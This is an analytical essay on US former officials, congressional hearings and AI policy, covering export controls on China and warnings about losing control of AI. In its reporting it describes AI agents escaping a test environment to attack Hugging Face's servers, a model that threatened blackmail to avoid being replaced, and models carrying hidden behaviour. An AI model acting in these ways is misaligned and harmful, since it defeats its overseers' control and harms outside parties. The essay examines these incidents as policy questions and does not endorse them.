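The letter probably didn't win over many Republicans in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, had sent Lutnick his own objections ten days earlier (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). Lutnick did not restore the ban. In August the administration arranged to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from chip sales to China, which Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), three House Democrats, called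 a "shake-down". In December the administration approved exports of a more powerful chip, the H200.

### Pottinger and Feith before Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on the H200 decision and the wider race with China on 14 January 2026. Pottinger, the first of three witnesses, chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish policy institute in Washington, and is a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution. In his statement, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (FDD, 2026), he compared selling China H200s to selling it the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet. He said the chips would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare, biological warfare and autonomous drones.

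Pottinger asked Congress to pass a law reversing the decision, to close the loopholes that let China make, buy or rent computing power, and to press allies to match American limits on chipmaking machines. He took care not to attack the president, so a conservative listener could agree with everything he said without feeling disloyal. He credited Trump with the first export controls, blamed "faulty arguments" that others had made to the administration, and suggested that members contact Trump directly.

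It is impossible to tell from the hearing whether his background made any difference, because the other witnesses had very different careers. Jon Finer, who had been principal deputy national security adviser under Biden, stressed that he was speaking in a personal capacity (Finer, 2026, *Written Statement of Jon Finer*). Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, told the committee that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security. He then said he had copied this message word for word from the Trump administration. Republicans on the committee could therefore get much the same case from an economist or from their own president's policy.

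In June, Feith gave the Senate Banking Committee a more detailed legislative programme. He wanted six bills, each meant to close a different gap:

- The AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before it licensed sensitive chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers build in ways of detecting smuggling.
- The Remote Access Security Act would cover rented computing power.
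- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict chipmaking machines.
- Two smaller bills dealt with the copying of American models and with foreign machinery in American chip factories.

Feith did mention two dangers from the misuse of AI. He called Anthropic's Mythos model a warning of how powerful AI-enabled hacking might become, and he expected similar warnings in biology. He used these dangers to explain why the United States should keep its technology from adversaries, and said that doing so was compatible with light regulation at home.

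His statement to the House Intelligence Committee is more revealing about loss of control, because he wrote it after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face but did not mention the attack in his section on AI laboratories. He must have finished the statement after the attack, since he referred to a disturbance on the power grid on 22 July. In the section, he described the laboratories as targets for China, which might use hacking, disloyal employees or distillation, in which a competitor questions a model many thousands of times and trains its own model on the answers. He also wanted data centres built "faster and at extraordinary scale".

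Some of what Feith asked for would still help against a misaligned system. He wanted laboratories to meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring and incident response. Like a spy, an AI agent inside a company needs accounts and permissions to do damage, so the controls that stop a spy could also stop the agent. But a company that looks only for spies would probably trust its own models with more access than it gives its employees.

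### Shedd on theft, Dees on control

David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, co-wrote *The Great Heist*, a book on Chinese espionage. Testifying before the House Select Committee on China on 25 June 2026, he described a campaign of theft by hackers, investors and academic partners. He said it costs about $600 billion a year, an estimate he attributed to a former FBI director. The hearing transcript, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), lists no current employer for him.

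Shedd mostly did not want new laws. He thought the government should teach companies what China was doing so that they would guard their most valuable secrets themselves. He also wanted prosecutors to bring more cases. When asked for the most useful step Congress could take against Chinese influence, he chose closing TikTok.

Shedd was less sure of himself on the technology. When Moolenaar asked about reports that Alibaba had used distillation against Anthropic, Shedd explained it as "simplifying the data" in expensive models and "dumbing it down". That roughly conveys the commercial result, a cheaper product, but not the method. As one would expect from his career, he knows more about how China steals secrets than about the technology it is stealing.

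A later exchange matters more for people who warn about loss of control. Representative Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, said he saw a growing pattern of attacks on AI and suspected that the Chinese Communist Party was involved, because it wanted Americans to stop. "I think you are spot-on," Shedd replied, adding that opposition to data centres was no coincidence. China has a motive to slow American AI, but Shedd offered no evidence that it was behind the opposition. Jason Smith, another Republican at the hearing, alleged that money from sources aligned with China had reached protest groups, but conceded that Americans had legitimate concerns of their own. If legislators come to see criticism of AI as Beijing's work, they can dismiss a call to slow down without considering it, even when it comes from a retired general.

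Retired Major General Robert Dees served in the Army for 31 years and commanded the 2nd Infantry Division in South Korea. In April 2026 he wrote *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026) about the dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. He objected that a few private firms had acquired a veto over how the country could use AI in war. He argued that China was adapting open-source models to military needs without any such obstacle, and he asked the U.S. government to invest in open-source models that it and its allies could audit, control and deploy.

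Dees used "control" and "misaligned" differently from how AI researchers usually do. He wanted the government, not a supplier, to control AI, and he called the structure of the American industry "fundamentally misaligned" with national defence. He did not discuss whether anyone can reliably control the systems. Government auditors with full access to a model might find faults that its developer had missed or kept quiet about. But once a developer has published a model openly, nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous, and China can download it too.

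### An FDD researcher on escaped agents

The attack on Hugging Face gave people who mostly write about China a reason to write about loss of control over AI. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies did so on 7 August 2026 in *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?*, published in The National Interest. Siskind, a former deputy director of the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, researches how adversaries use AI against the United States and its allies.

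Siskind described how the agents had cheated on a test by breaking out of it and attacking a real company. She blamed OpenAI, where people had turned down the models' safety limits, designed the sealed environment, and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. "AI models are not forces of nature," she wrote. She was equally critical of Anthropic, which had called for a temporary global pause while continuing to build more powerful models. The essay's subtitle calls for stronger federal oversight, and the extract on FDD's website does not mention China.

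At least one researcher at a hawkish institute responded to a real incident without making it about China. Her explanation leaves out why the agents tried to cheat. Better isolation and fewer tools might have contained them, but would not prevent more capable agents from finding another way out. She treated the incident as negligence, which regulators know how to punish. Conservatives who dislike technology companies may find that easier to accept than a warning about machines with goals of their own. Feith, who also wrote after the attack, left it out of his statement to the House Intelligence Committee, and two writers are too few to show which response is more typical.

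| Speaker and former post | Current affiliation | Main threat | Main request | Misalignment or loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 letter, 20 signers | Various; Americans for Responsible Innovation published it | Chinese military and commercial AI | Block H20 sales | No |
| Pottinger, deputy national security adviser | FDD; Hoover Institution | Chinese military AI | Ban advanced chip sales by law | No |
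| Feith, State Department and National Security Council | Hudson Institute | Loss of the lead in computing power | Six bills on chips and model theft | No; misuse only |
| Feith, House Intelligence Committee | Hudson Institute | Spying and sabotage | A counterintelligence strategy for technology | No |
| Shedd, acting director, Defense Intelligence Agency | None given | Theft of secrets | Educate companies; prosecute more | No |
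| Dees, Army major general | None given | Companies' veto over military AI | Open-source models under government control | No; "misaligned" describes the industry |
| Siskind, Department of Homeland Security | FDD | Careless AI companies | Stronger federal oversight | Yes: agents "went rogue" |

The hearings were about China, so the witnesses had little reason to raise other subjects, though they could have. In 2025, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, had warned the Select Committee on China about loss of control of AI.

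### Would a lead buy time for safety?

People who fear loss of control can also support export controls, for a reason that Pottinger and Feith did not give. They can argue that slowing China would lengthen the American lead, so that American developers could stop when something goes wrong without falling behind. If the developers lead by 12 months and spend six of them investigating a model that deceives its testers, they are still six months ahead when they resume. With a lead of only four months, the same pause would leave them two months behind, and they would be under great pressure not to take it.

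The argument depends on export controls lengthening the lead, and conservatives disagree about whether they do. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalled voting in 1998 to control satellite exports as strictly as missile exports. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He feared the same would happen with chips, and noted that Huawei had shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Feith answered that China had been trying to become self-sufficient long before the controls, and had succeeded in industries that the United States never restricted in the same way, such as solar panels and electric cars.

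Huawei is growing fast from a low base. At that pace, it would ship about 1.1 million chips in 2026. Feith put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's, so the 1.1 million would be equal in power to roughly 140,000 to 230,000 of Nvidia's. He cited an estimate of 6.9 million chips for American production. Even on the congressman's figures, then, Huawei would produce about 2% to 3% as much computing power as American production. Neither Pottinger nor Feith estimated how many months of lead this gap represents, which a developer deciding whether to pause would need to know.

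Even a long lead doesn't make AI safer unless somebody uses it to be more cautious, and its advocates mostly wanted to use it to move faster. Brian Mast, the Republican who chaired the January hearing, said in his opening remarks that AI helps to improve other AI, so that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). Researchers who fear loss of control worry about this process because it could become too fast for people to supervise, but Mast saw it as a reason to hurry. Feith's summary of his own advice was that America should "innovate aggressively at home".

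American companies are also racing one another. Even with a 12-month lead over China, a laboratory that paused could be overtaken by an American rival one month behind, so a pause would probably have to bind all of them. That requires domestic rules of the kind the administration refused in 2026. The safety argument depends on both export controls and oversight of American laboratories, and Carson's group is unusual in asking for both.

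The lead has some value even without such rules. A government that ignores the danger today may change its mind after a serious accident, and it will have more room to act if China is well behind. But a future government would have to choose to use the lead this way, since no law in 2026 required anyone to do so.

### What Congress and the administration did

Congress moved slowly at first. A measure by Senator Jim Banks in the annual defence bill would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips, but Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove it in 2025, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a set of export-control bills, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). In June, Sobolik, Moore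 and Birenbaum asked for such provisions in the next defence bill in their *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026). Michael Sobolik had also signed the H20 letter.

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department authorised exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that Mast released in November, reported in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). But Feith told senators that China had received no H200s as of April, perhaps because Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia later stopped selling them.

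A scandal then changed the politics. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company already suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang admitted to an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board.

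On 16 November BIS issued a rule on rented computing power, the gap Feith and others had complained about. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies based in China or about 20 other countries more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are American companies that report on the chips' use. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

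The Senate's defence bill already contained the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts when the scandal peaked. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributed their new momentum to the scandal and the Democrats' election victory. Officials had given technical advice on the legislation, and the White House had added provisions to one of the three acts, but the administration had not endorsed the bills. In early December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include all three in the final defence package, which Congress still had to pass.

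Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee and had heard Feith recommend the same three bills in June. Feith's testimony doesn't necessarily explain the result, because members of both parties had already sponsored the bills, and the changes between June and December were the scandal and the election. Nobody involved has said publicly that a former official's testimony changed his vote.

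## Former Pentagon officials who lead AI-policy groups

Mark Beall and Brad Carson held senior jobs at the Pentagon and now press Washington for rules on advanced AI. Like Pottinger and Feith, they want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they also warn in public that people could lose control of AI systems. Beall made both points to the House Select Committee on China one morning in June 2025, and the transcript shows which point Republicans took up.

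### Their careers and their groups' money

Beall worked in the Pentagon's policy office on the Middle East and South Asia, homeland defence and counterterrorism. He then advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on great-power competition and later ran strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*. The Defense Department had created the centre to speed up its use of AI. He later co-founded Gladstone AI, a company concerned with the security of frontier models, and helped write a report for the State Department on their risks. He therefore knows AI better than most former officials do, though as a policy specialist rather than a researcher. He also comments on AI for Fox News, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*.

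Beall is now president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group whose main concern is loss of control over AI. Its chief operating officer, Jeffrey Starr, wrote in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a 2025 fundraising appeal, that the staff discuss this risk openly with legislators. He wrote that over the previous year they had held more than two dozen private events, mostly dinners, with key members of Congress, and had split their time about evenly between Republicans and Democrats. They ask for security rules for data centres and more openness from AI developers. Because Starr was raising money, he had every reason to describe the dinners as a success, and outsiders can't check how the Republican guests responded.

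The network is small and needed $1.17 million for 2025. Individuals had given $629,000 of that and pledged another $125,000, and one donor then responded to Starr's appeal with $100,000. Its sister organisation, the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, planned a budget of $3.87 million for 2026, according to Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*. The Manifund appeal also mentions an article that Beall co-wrote for the New York Post, calling for guardrails on superintelligence before it is too late.

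Carson served two terms as a Democratic congressman from Oklahoma and later did weapons intelligence for the Navy in Iraq, where he earned a Bronze Star. Under President Obama he was general counsel of the Army, under secretary of the Army and, from 2015, acting under secretary of defence for personnel and readiness, according to Coruzant. Republicans who look him up will find both his Bronze Star and his career as a Democrat.

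He founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in late 2023 with Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur. The group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names the Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and Inclusive Abundance Action among its donors and states that the group takes no money from for-profit corporations. Coefficient Giving used to be called Open Philanthropy, a name that at least one Republican has treated as a warning sign. At the June 2025 hearing, Ashley Hinson of Iowa remarked that people at Anthropic had worked in "open philanthropy" and in the Biden administration, and asked Anthropic's witness how the company managed conflicts of interest.

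Carson also helps to lead Public First Action, which he founded in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson said in April 2026 that it had more than $50 million, over forty times what Beall's network needed for a year. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group's only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One of them, Public First, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

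Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing who gave it, while asking AI companies to be more transparent. Vice President Vance suspected that AI executives who asked for regulation were serving their own companies, and listeners who share his suspicion could extend it to Carson, because one of those companies finances Public First Action, his political group. Carson's other organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes no corporate money, but few listeners will distinguish between the two.

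Lobbying records suggest that Stewart links Carson's campaign with Beall's. He registered with the Clerk of the House of Representatives as a lobbyist on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* describes the network's lobbying in almost the same words and reports that it hired the firm Skyline Capitol. If the network was Stewart's client, both former Pentagon officials turned to the same former Republican congressman for help in reaching his party.

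Carson doesn't rely on national security to persuade people. He told Roll Call (*Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI*, 2026) that voters' worries about jobs and children's safety would eventually push Congress to regulate. He also links AI's current harms to loss of control. If chatbots and biased algorithms weaken people's thinking and damage democratic institutions, he thinks those institutions will be less able to deal with misaligned AI later. He wants "reasonable guardrails" and opposes both selling the best American chips to China and blocking states from regulating AI.

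### Beall's two races

The Select Committee on China heard three witnesses on 25 June 2025 at a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). They were Beall; Thomas Mahnken, another former defence official, who runs the think tank Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, opened by describing AI as the central technology of a new Cold War.

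Beall argued that people who talk about an AI race with China confuse two races. One is for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, and he thought legislators understood it well because great powers have always competed in this way. The other is towards superintelligence, and he described it as humanity against time. Prominent scientists had warned that people might lose control of such systems. If nobody can control superintelligence, a country would not win by building it first, as it could in the race for advantage. Beall said the result could be a crisis if any nation built superintelligence under present conditions.

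His programme had three parts, which he called protect, promote and prepare. To protect American technology, he wanted to stop Chinese buyers from smuggling chips and Chinese companies from renting them. To promote it, he wanted "deregulation and acceleration", faster military adoption and exports to allies. To prepare for superintelligence, he asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether AI systems could escape control or be used as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he also wanted a narrow dialogue with China about limits that each side could verify.

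The weak point in Beall's argument is that the race for commercial and military advantage uses the same chips, laboratories and models as the race to superintelligence. When a company trains a better model to sell to banks or the Air Force, it also moves closer to superintelligence, so a government that accelerates to gain an advantage leaves less time to prepare. Beall came closest to answering this when he said that relative speed matters more than absolute speed. The United States could stay ahead by slowing China as well as by speeding up its own work. That would justify export controls, but it is hard to reconcile with his call for acceleration.

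Later in the hearing, when asked for a red line, he gave a clearer boundary, the point at which a system as capable as a human being could take charge of its own development and build its successors. A government could in principle promote every use of AI short of that point and forbid the rest. But companies hand over their research to AI gradually, first the coding, then the experiments, then the choice of what to try next, so the testers Beall wanted would have to decide how much automation is too much. Verification would be even harder, because inspectors could count the chips in a Chinese data centre far more easily than they could find out what the chips were being used to train.

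Beall also conflated loss of control with misuse. He warned that superintelligent systems "in the wrong hands and without guardrails" could destroy electric grids, create incurable viruses and empty bank accounts. A hostile government might do all of that deliberately with a system that obeyed it perfectly. He added that the danger would be greatest if a hostile nation such as China built superintelligence first. That is true of misuse, but much less obviously true of a system that nobody controls.

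Beall (2025) was blunter in his written statement, which said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, and suggested that the United States and China might need a treaty. He left out all three points when he spoke. The "existential crisis" became a "crisis", the possible "deal" with Beijing became room for a discussion, and he promised to explain how Congress could "assure American victory". But he also mentioned the classified testing programme and said that humans might lose control of very advanced AI, neither of which he had done in writing. The spoken version made the danger plainer and the remedy more acceptable to a committee focused on competition with China.

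### Mahnken's one race

Mahnken described a single contest, between the United States and China. He said the United States could fail if it let China steal its innovations, or if it were to "take counsel of our fears" and slow down. He made the same case in his prepared text, *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (Mahnken, 2025), which does not mention loss of control.

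He did see a danger in how China might use AI. He said the Chinese armed forces treat war as a science with correct answers, and he worried that their commanders would let algorithms decide. They might trust a machine's plan for taking Taiwan and start a war they could not win. A career in defence is good preparation for judging that risk, because the risk lies in what commanders do with advice. It differs from misalignment because commanders can rely too much on an AI system even if it has no goals of its own.

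Mahnken had less support for his suspicion that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about the risks of AI. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Signing a declaration is easy, but it shows that Chinese officials had at least discussed the subject.

Beall and Mahnken had both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, and their advice overlapped on chips, theft and military adoption. They differed on whether AI itself could get out of human control. Beall's unusual interest in that question probably comes more from his later work on frontier models than from his time at the Pentagon, since Mahnken worked there too.

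### What Republicans took up

Seven Republicans questioned the witnesses. All of them asked about competition, and three also asked about control or safety.

| Republican member | Control or safety | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar, Michigan | None | Chip smuggling; export controls |
| Darin LaHood, Illinois | None | Whether state AI laws would slow the country down |
| Neal Dunn, Florida | A model that attempted blackmail; hidden behaviour in Chinese models | Dangers to watch for in Chinese AI |
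| Dusty Johnson, South Dakota | Whether safety costs speed | Data centres abroad; the need to win |
| Ashley Hinson, Iowa | None | Allies, imitation and espionage |
| Zach Nunn, Iowa | None | AI as a new Cold War; cyberattacks |
| Nathaniel Moran, Texas | AI that conducts its own research | Electricity; keeping China from the same capability |

Dunn asked the most direct question about misalignment. Anthropic had put its Claude Opus 4 model in charge of a fictional company's email, where it found out that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to expose him. Dunn asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, whereas nobody would hear about it in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could change its behaviour after six months. Clark said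 that developers could hide such behaviour in a model, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test for it. Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better". It was Clark, the technology company's witness, who turned this exchange to China, not either of the former officials.

Within an hour of Beall's warning about uncontrollable machines, Johnson had turned it into a reason to go faster. He told the committee that anybody who felt no urgency was not paying attention, and that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then recalled Beall as saying that a global crisis could follow "if we lose this race", but Beall had said that one could follow if *any* nation built superintelligence. Johnson concluded, "We have got to win," and asked where to put the data centres.

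Johnson returned to the subject of safety, which he thought was at odds with speed. Clark disagreed and compared safety features to airbags and seat belts, which had helped sell cars. Mahnken agreed with Johnson that too much attention to safety could slow the country down.

Moran came closest to Beall's concern. He had learned that AI systems might soon conduct their own research and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". But he asked how the United States could use this while denying it to China, and where to draw a red line that China must not cross. Beall answered that "AI systems are not really built. They are grown", and proposed drawing the line at systems that build their own successors, whichever country they belong to. Moran agreed that this was critical, said it reminded him of the days when America became a superpower, and ended by repeating that the country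 had to win.

No Republican asked about Beall's testing programme or his proposed dialogue with Beijing. The committee exists to study competition with China, and Moolenaar had chosen the subject, so Beall's Pentagon background is not to blame. Democrats were divided. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, had used a clip from *The Matrix* to raise the danger of rogue AI before any witness spoke, and announced a bill to require that highly capable AI be safe before release. Seth Moulton asked how to begin negotiating international norms. Jill Tokuda asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of its own systems, but her time had run out, so she requested a written answer. Ritchie Torres, however, expected the first country to reach superintelligence to become the superpower of the century, which is close to the opposite of what Beall had written.

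Conservative readers heard even less about superintelligence from him. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted Beall only on nuclear power. He had told LaHood that a hands-off approach to nuclear energy led to an accident and then to rules so strict that the industry withered, and that modest federal guardrails on AI could prevent the same overreaction. The argument suits people who dislike regulation, but the history behind it is doubtful, since the federal government licensed every commercial reactor before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

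### Eli Crane's question

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL who had served in combat, raised the dangers of AI at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The roundtable, held on a Thursday in mid-April 2026, probably the 16th, was a discussion between legislators, executives and academics, not a formal hearing. Crane accepted that AI was here to stay, then asked whether anybody on the panel thought that, in racing ahead, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

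Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, did not think AI was going to kill us, but he wanted the federal government to fund substantial safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Although Beall lobbies against loss of control, the only warning the report attributes to him is that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national-security concerns. The report paraphrases him in one sentence and does not present the warning as a reply to Crane, so he may well have said more about control.

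John McGuire of Virginia, another Republican at the table, had a different worry about control. He feared that a model might stop American forces from taking lethal action on moral grounds. The commander would then have lost control of the system because of values its developer had trained into it. When told that AI must stay under human control, some Republicans will probably think of McGuire's case before Crane's.

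Crane's question is evidence that a conservative veteran can take the risk of extinction seriously without a former official prompting him. Anthropic had just announced the limits on its Mythos model, and several legislators at the roundtable said the news troubled them.

### The Hugging Face breach and the letter of 30 July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that the agents broke out, discussed how to find more security flaws, and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

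On 30 July Carson and 14 others asked President Trump to open an investigation into the breach with the help of independent auditors. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they called the breach a "warning shot". They wanted investigators to find out how it happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting rules were good enough, and how to prevent another. They pointed out that the agents had acted without human direction and cited Claude's attempted blackmail as an earlier sign that models can behave in ways their developers do not intend. The signers were therefore warning about misalignment, and although their letter is about national security, it never mentions China.

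They also wrote with their reader in mind, praising OpenAI for reporting the incident, thanking Trump for his work on AI risks, and presenting the investigation as a way to build on his June executive order. They promised that new protections would preserve America's leadership in AI.

Carson is the only signer confirmed to be a former official, and he signed as president of his group without mentioning the Pentagon. The second signer is Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. The rest are mostly staff of research and advocacy organisations, such as Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and Palisade Research. On the H20 letter a year earlier, ten people besides Carson listed a government post or military rank. Campaigners brought former officials together to oppose selling that chip to China, but did not do so over the clearest case yet of AI agents escaping a test. They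 had only days to collect signatures, which may explain some of the difference.

It is unclear whether the administration opened the investigation, but Senator Hawley, a Republican, began his own into OpenAI. The problem extended beyond one company. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) attributed attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States to badly designed experiments by AI companies, and cited a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. They argued that the government should regulate how companies develop and test AI, because the companies had not yet released the models in these incidents to the public.

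The administration's policy does not fill that gap. The September accord relies on companies to regulate themselves, and in November TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) described the government's approach as a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. Such an examination may catch a model that could help hackers once customers have it, but it would come too late to stop agents that escape while their developer is still testing them, as happened at Hugging Face. The signers of the July letter had asked for a view into companies' internal testing for this reason.

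Many of the public warnings that followed came from people in the industry. David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's main safety policy, resigned and called for the layers of redundant safeguards that aviation and nuclear power use, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Quits Over 'Broken Culture', Calls For Aviation-Like Safety*. Retired officers could speak about this with authority, since many have run aircraft, reactors or weapons where one person's mistake must not cause a disaster.

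Beall and Carson will have a more receptive Congress in January. Lau and colleagues reported that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. They also reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A Democratic majority makes hearings on loss of control over AI easier to arrange, but it could turn the subject into a Democratic cause. Starr named rapid partisan polarisation as one of the three things most likely to make the AI Policy Network fail.

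## Former officials who endorse limits on superintelligence

Mark Beall wrote to Congress that nobody could win a race to superintelligence, and four months later he signed a public call to prohibit it. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Both had held far more senior posts than Beall, and a prohibition goes further than the tests and investigations that other former officials requested. But neither Mullen nor Rice seems to have publicly explained why they signed, which limits what conservatives can learn from their signatures.

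### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the 30-word statement on 22 October 2025. Its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports going ahead.

The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that would outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), set a lower bar of "most" cognitive tasks. A system could therefore be prohibited under one definition but allowed under the other.

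The signers also left open who would enforce a ban and how many scientists make a consensus. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier that year, called the statement counterproductive. Ball argued that only a global body with almost unchecked power could stop superintelligence, and that existing research could hardly continue if developers had to prove safety first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of signing a demand before the details exist, but a government that acted on the demand would still have to deal with Ball's objections.

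The institute published a poll on the same day. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only once it was shown to be safe and controllable. 5% favoured unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, since people can want some regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

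The number of signatures grew quickly. On the day of release, CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported more than 700 and Fortune (2025) more than 1,000, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, later reported more than 29,000, and Zvi counted 32,214 in late October. The total was almost 65,000 when the institute sent out its October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Later figures conflict. The statement's own page showed 71,390 around July 2026, including 5,000 from another group's petition, but the institute's list of its open letters, which dates from 24 March 2026 or later, gave 134,015. None of these totals shows how many signers are conservatives.

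### Mullen and Rice beside Bannon and Beck

Mullen chaired the Joint Chiefs from 2007 to 2011, under Presidents Bush and Obama, according to NTI's *Admiral Michael G. Mullen, USN (ret.)*. Hardin named him and Rice in the press release but quoted neither. Two less famous former officials gave reasons. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, wrote that nobody should unleash superintelligence until its developers know it cannot escape human control. Beall wrote that "prudence demands we listen" when AI researchers warn of extinction.

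The preamble mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national-security risks and extinction, so a signature alone does not show which of these dangers worries the signer. Mullen may fear loss of control, or he may mainly fear what a hostile state could do with superintelligence.

The organisers seem to have counted on Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, rather than Admiral Mullen, to reach conservatives. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press report, described Bannon and Beck's presence as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement. It described Mullen as an officer who had served under both parties and Rice as a Democratic foreign-policy expert.

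Other journalists mentioned the two mainly to show how varied the signers were. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) led with Bannon and Beck. Fortune cited Bannon and Mullen as examples of diversity among "policy and national security figures". CyberScoop wrote that the political names ranged from Bannon to Rice and Mullen, which grouped Mullen, a career officer, with Rice, a Democrat, in contrast to Bannon. That could weaken Mullen's appeal to Republicans, who might otherwise see him as neutral. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same letter.

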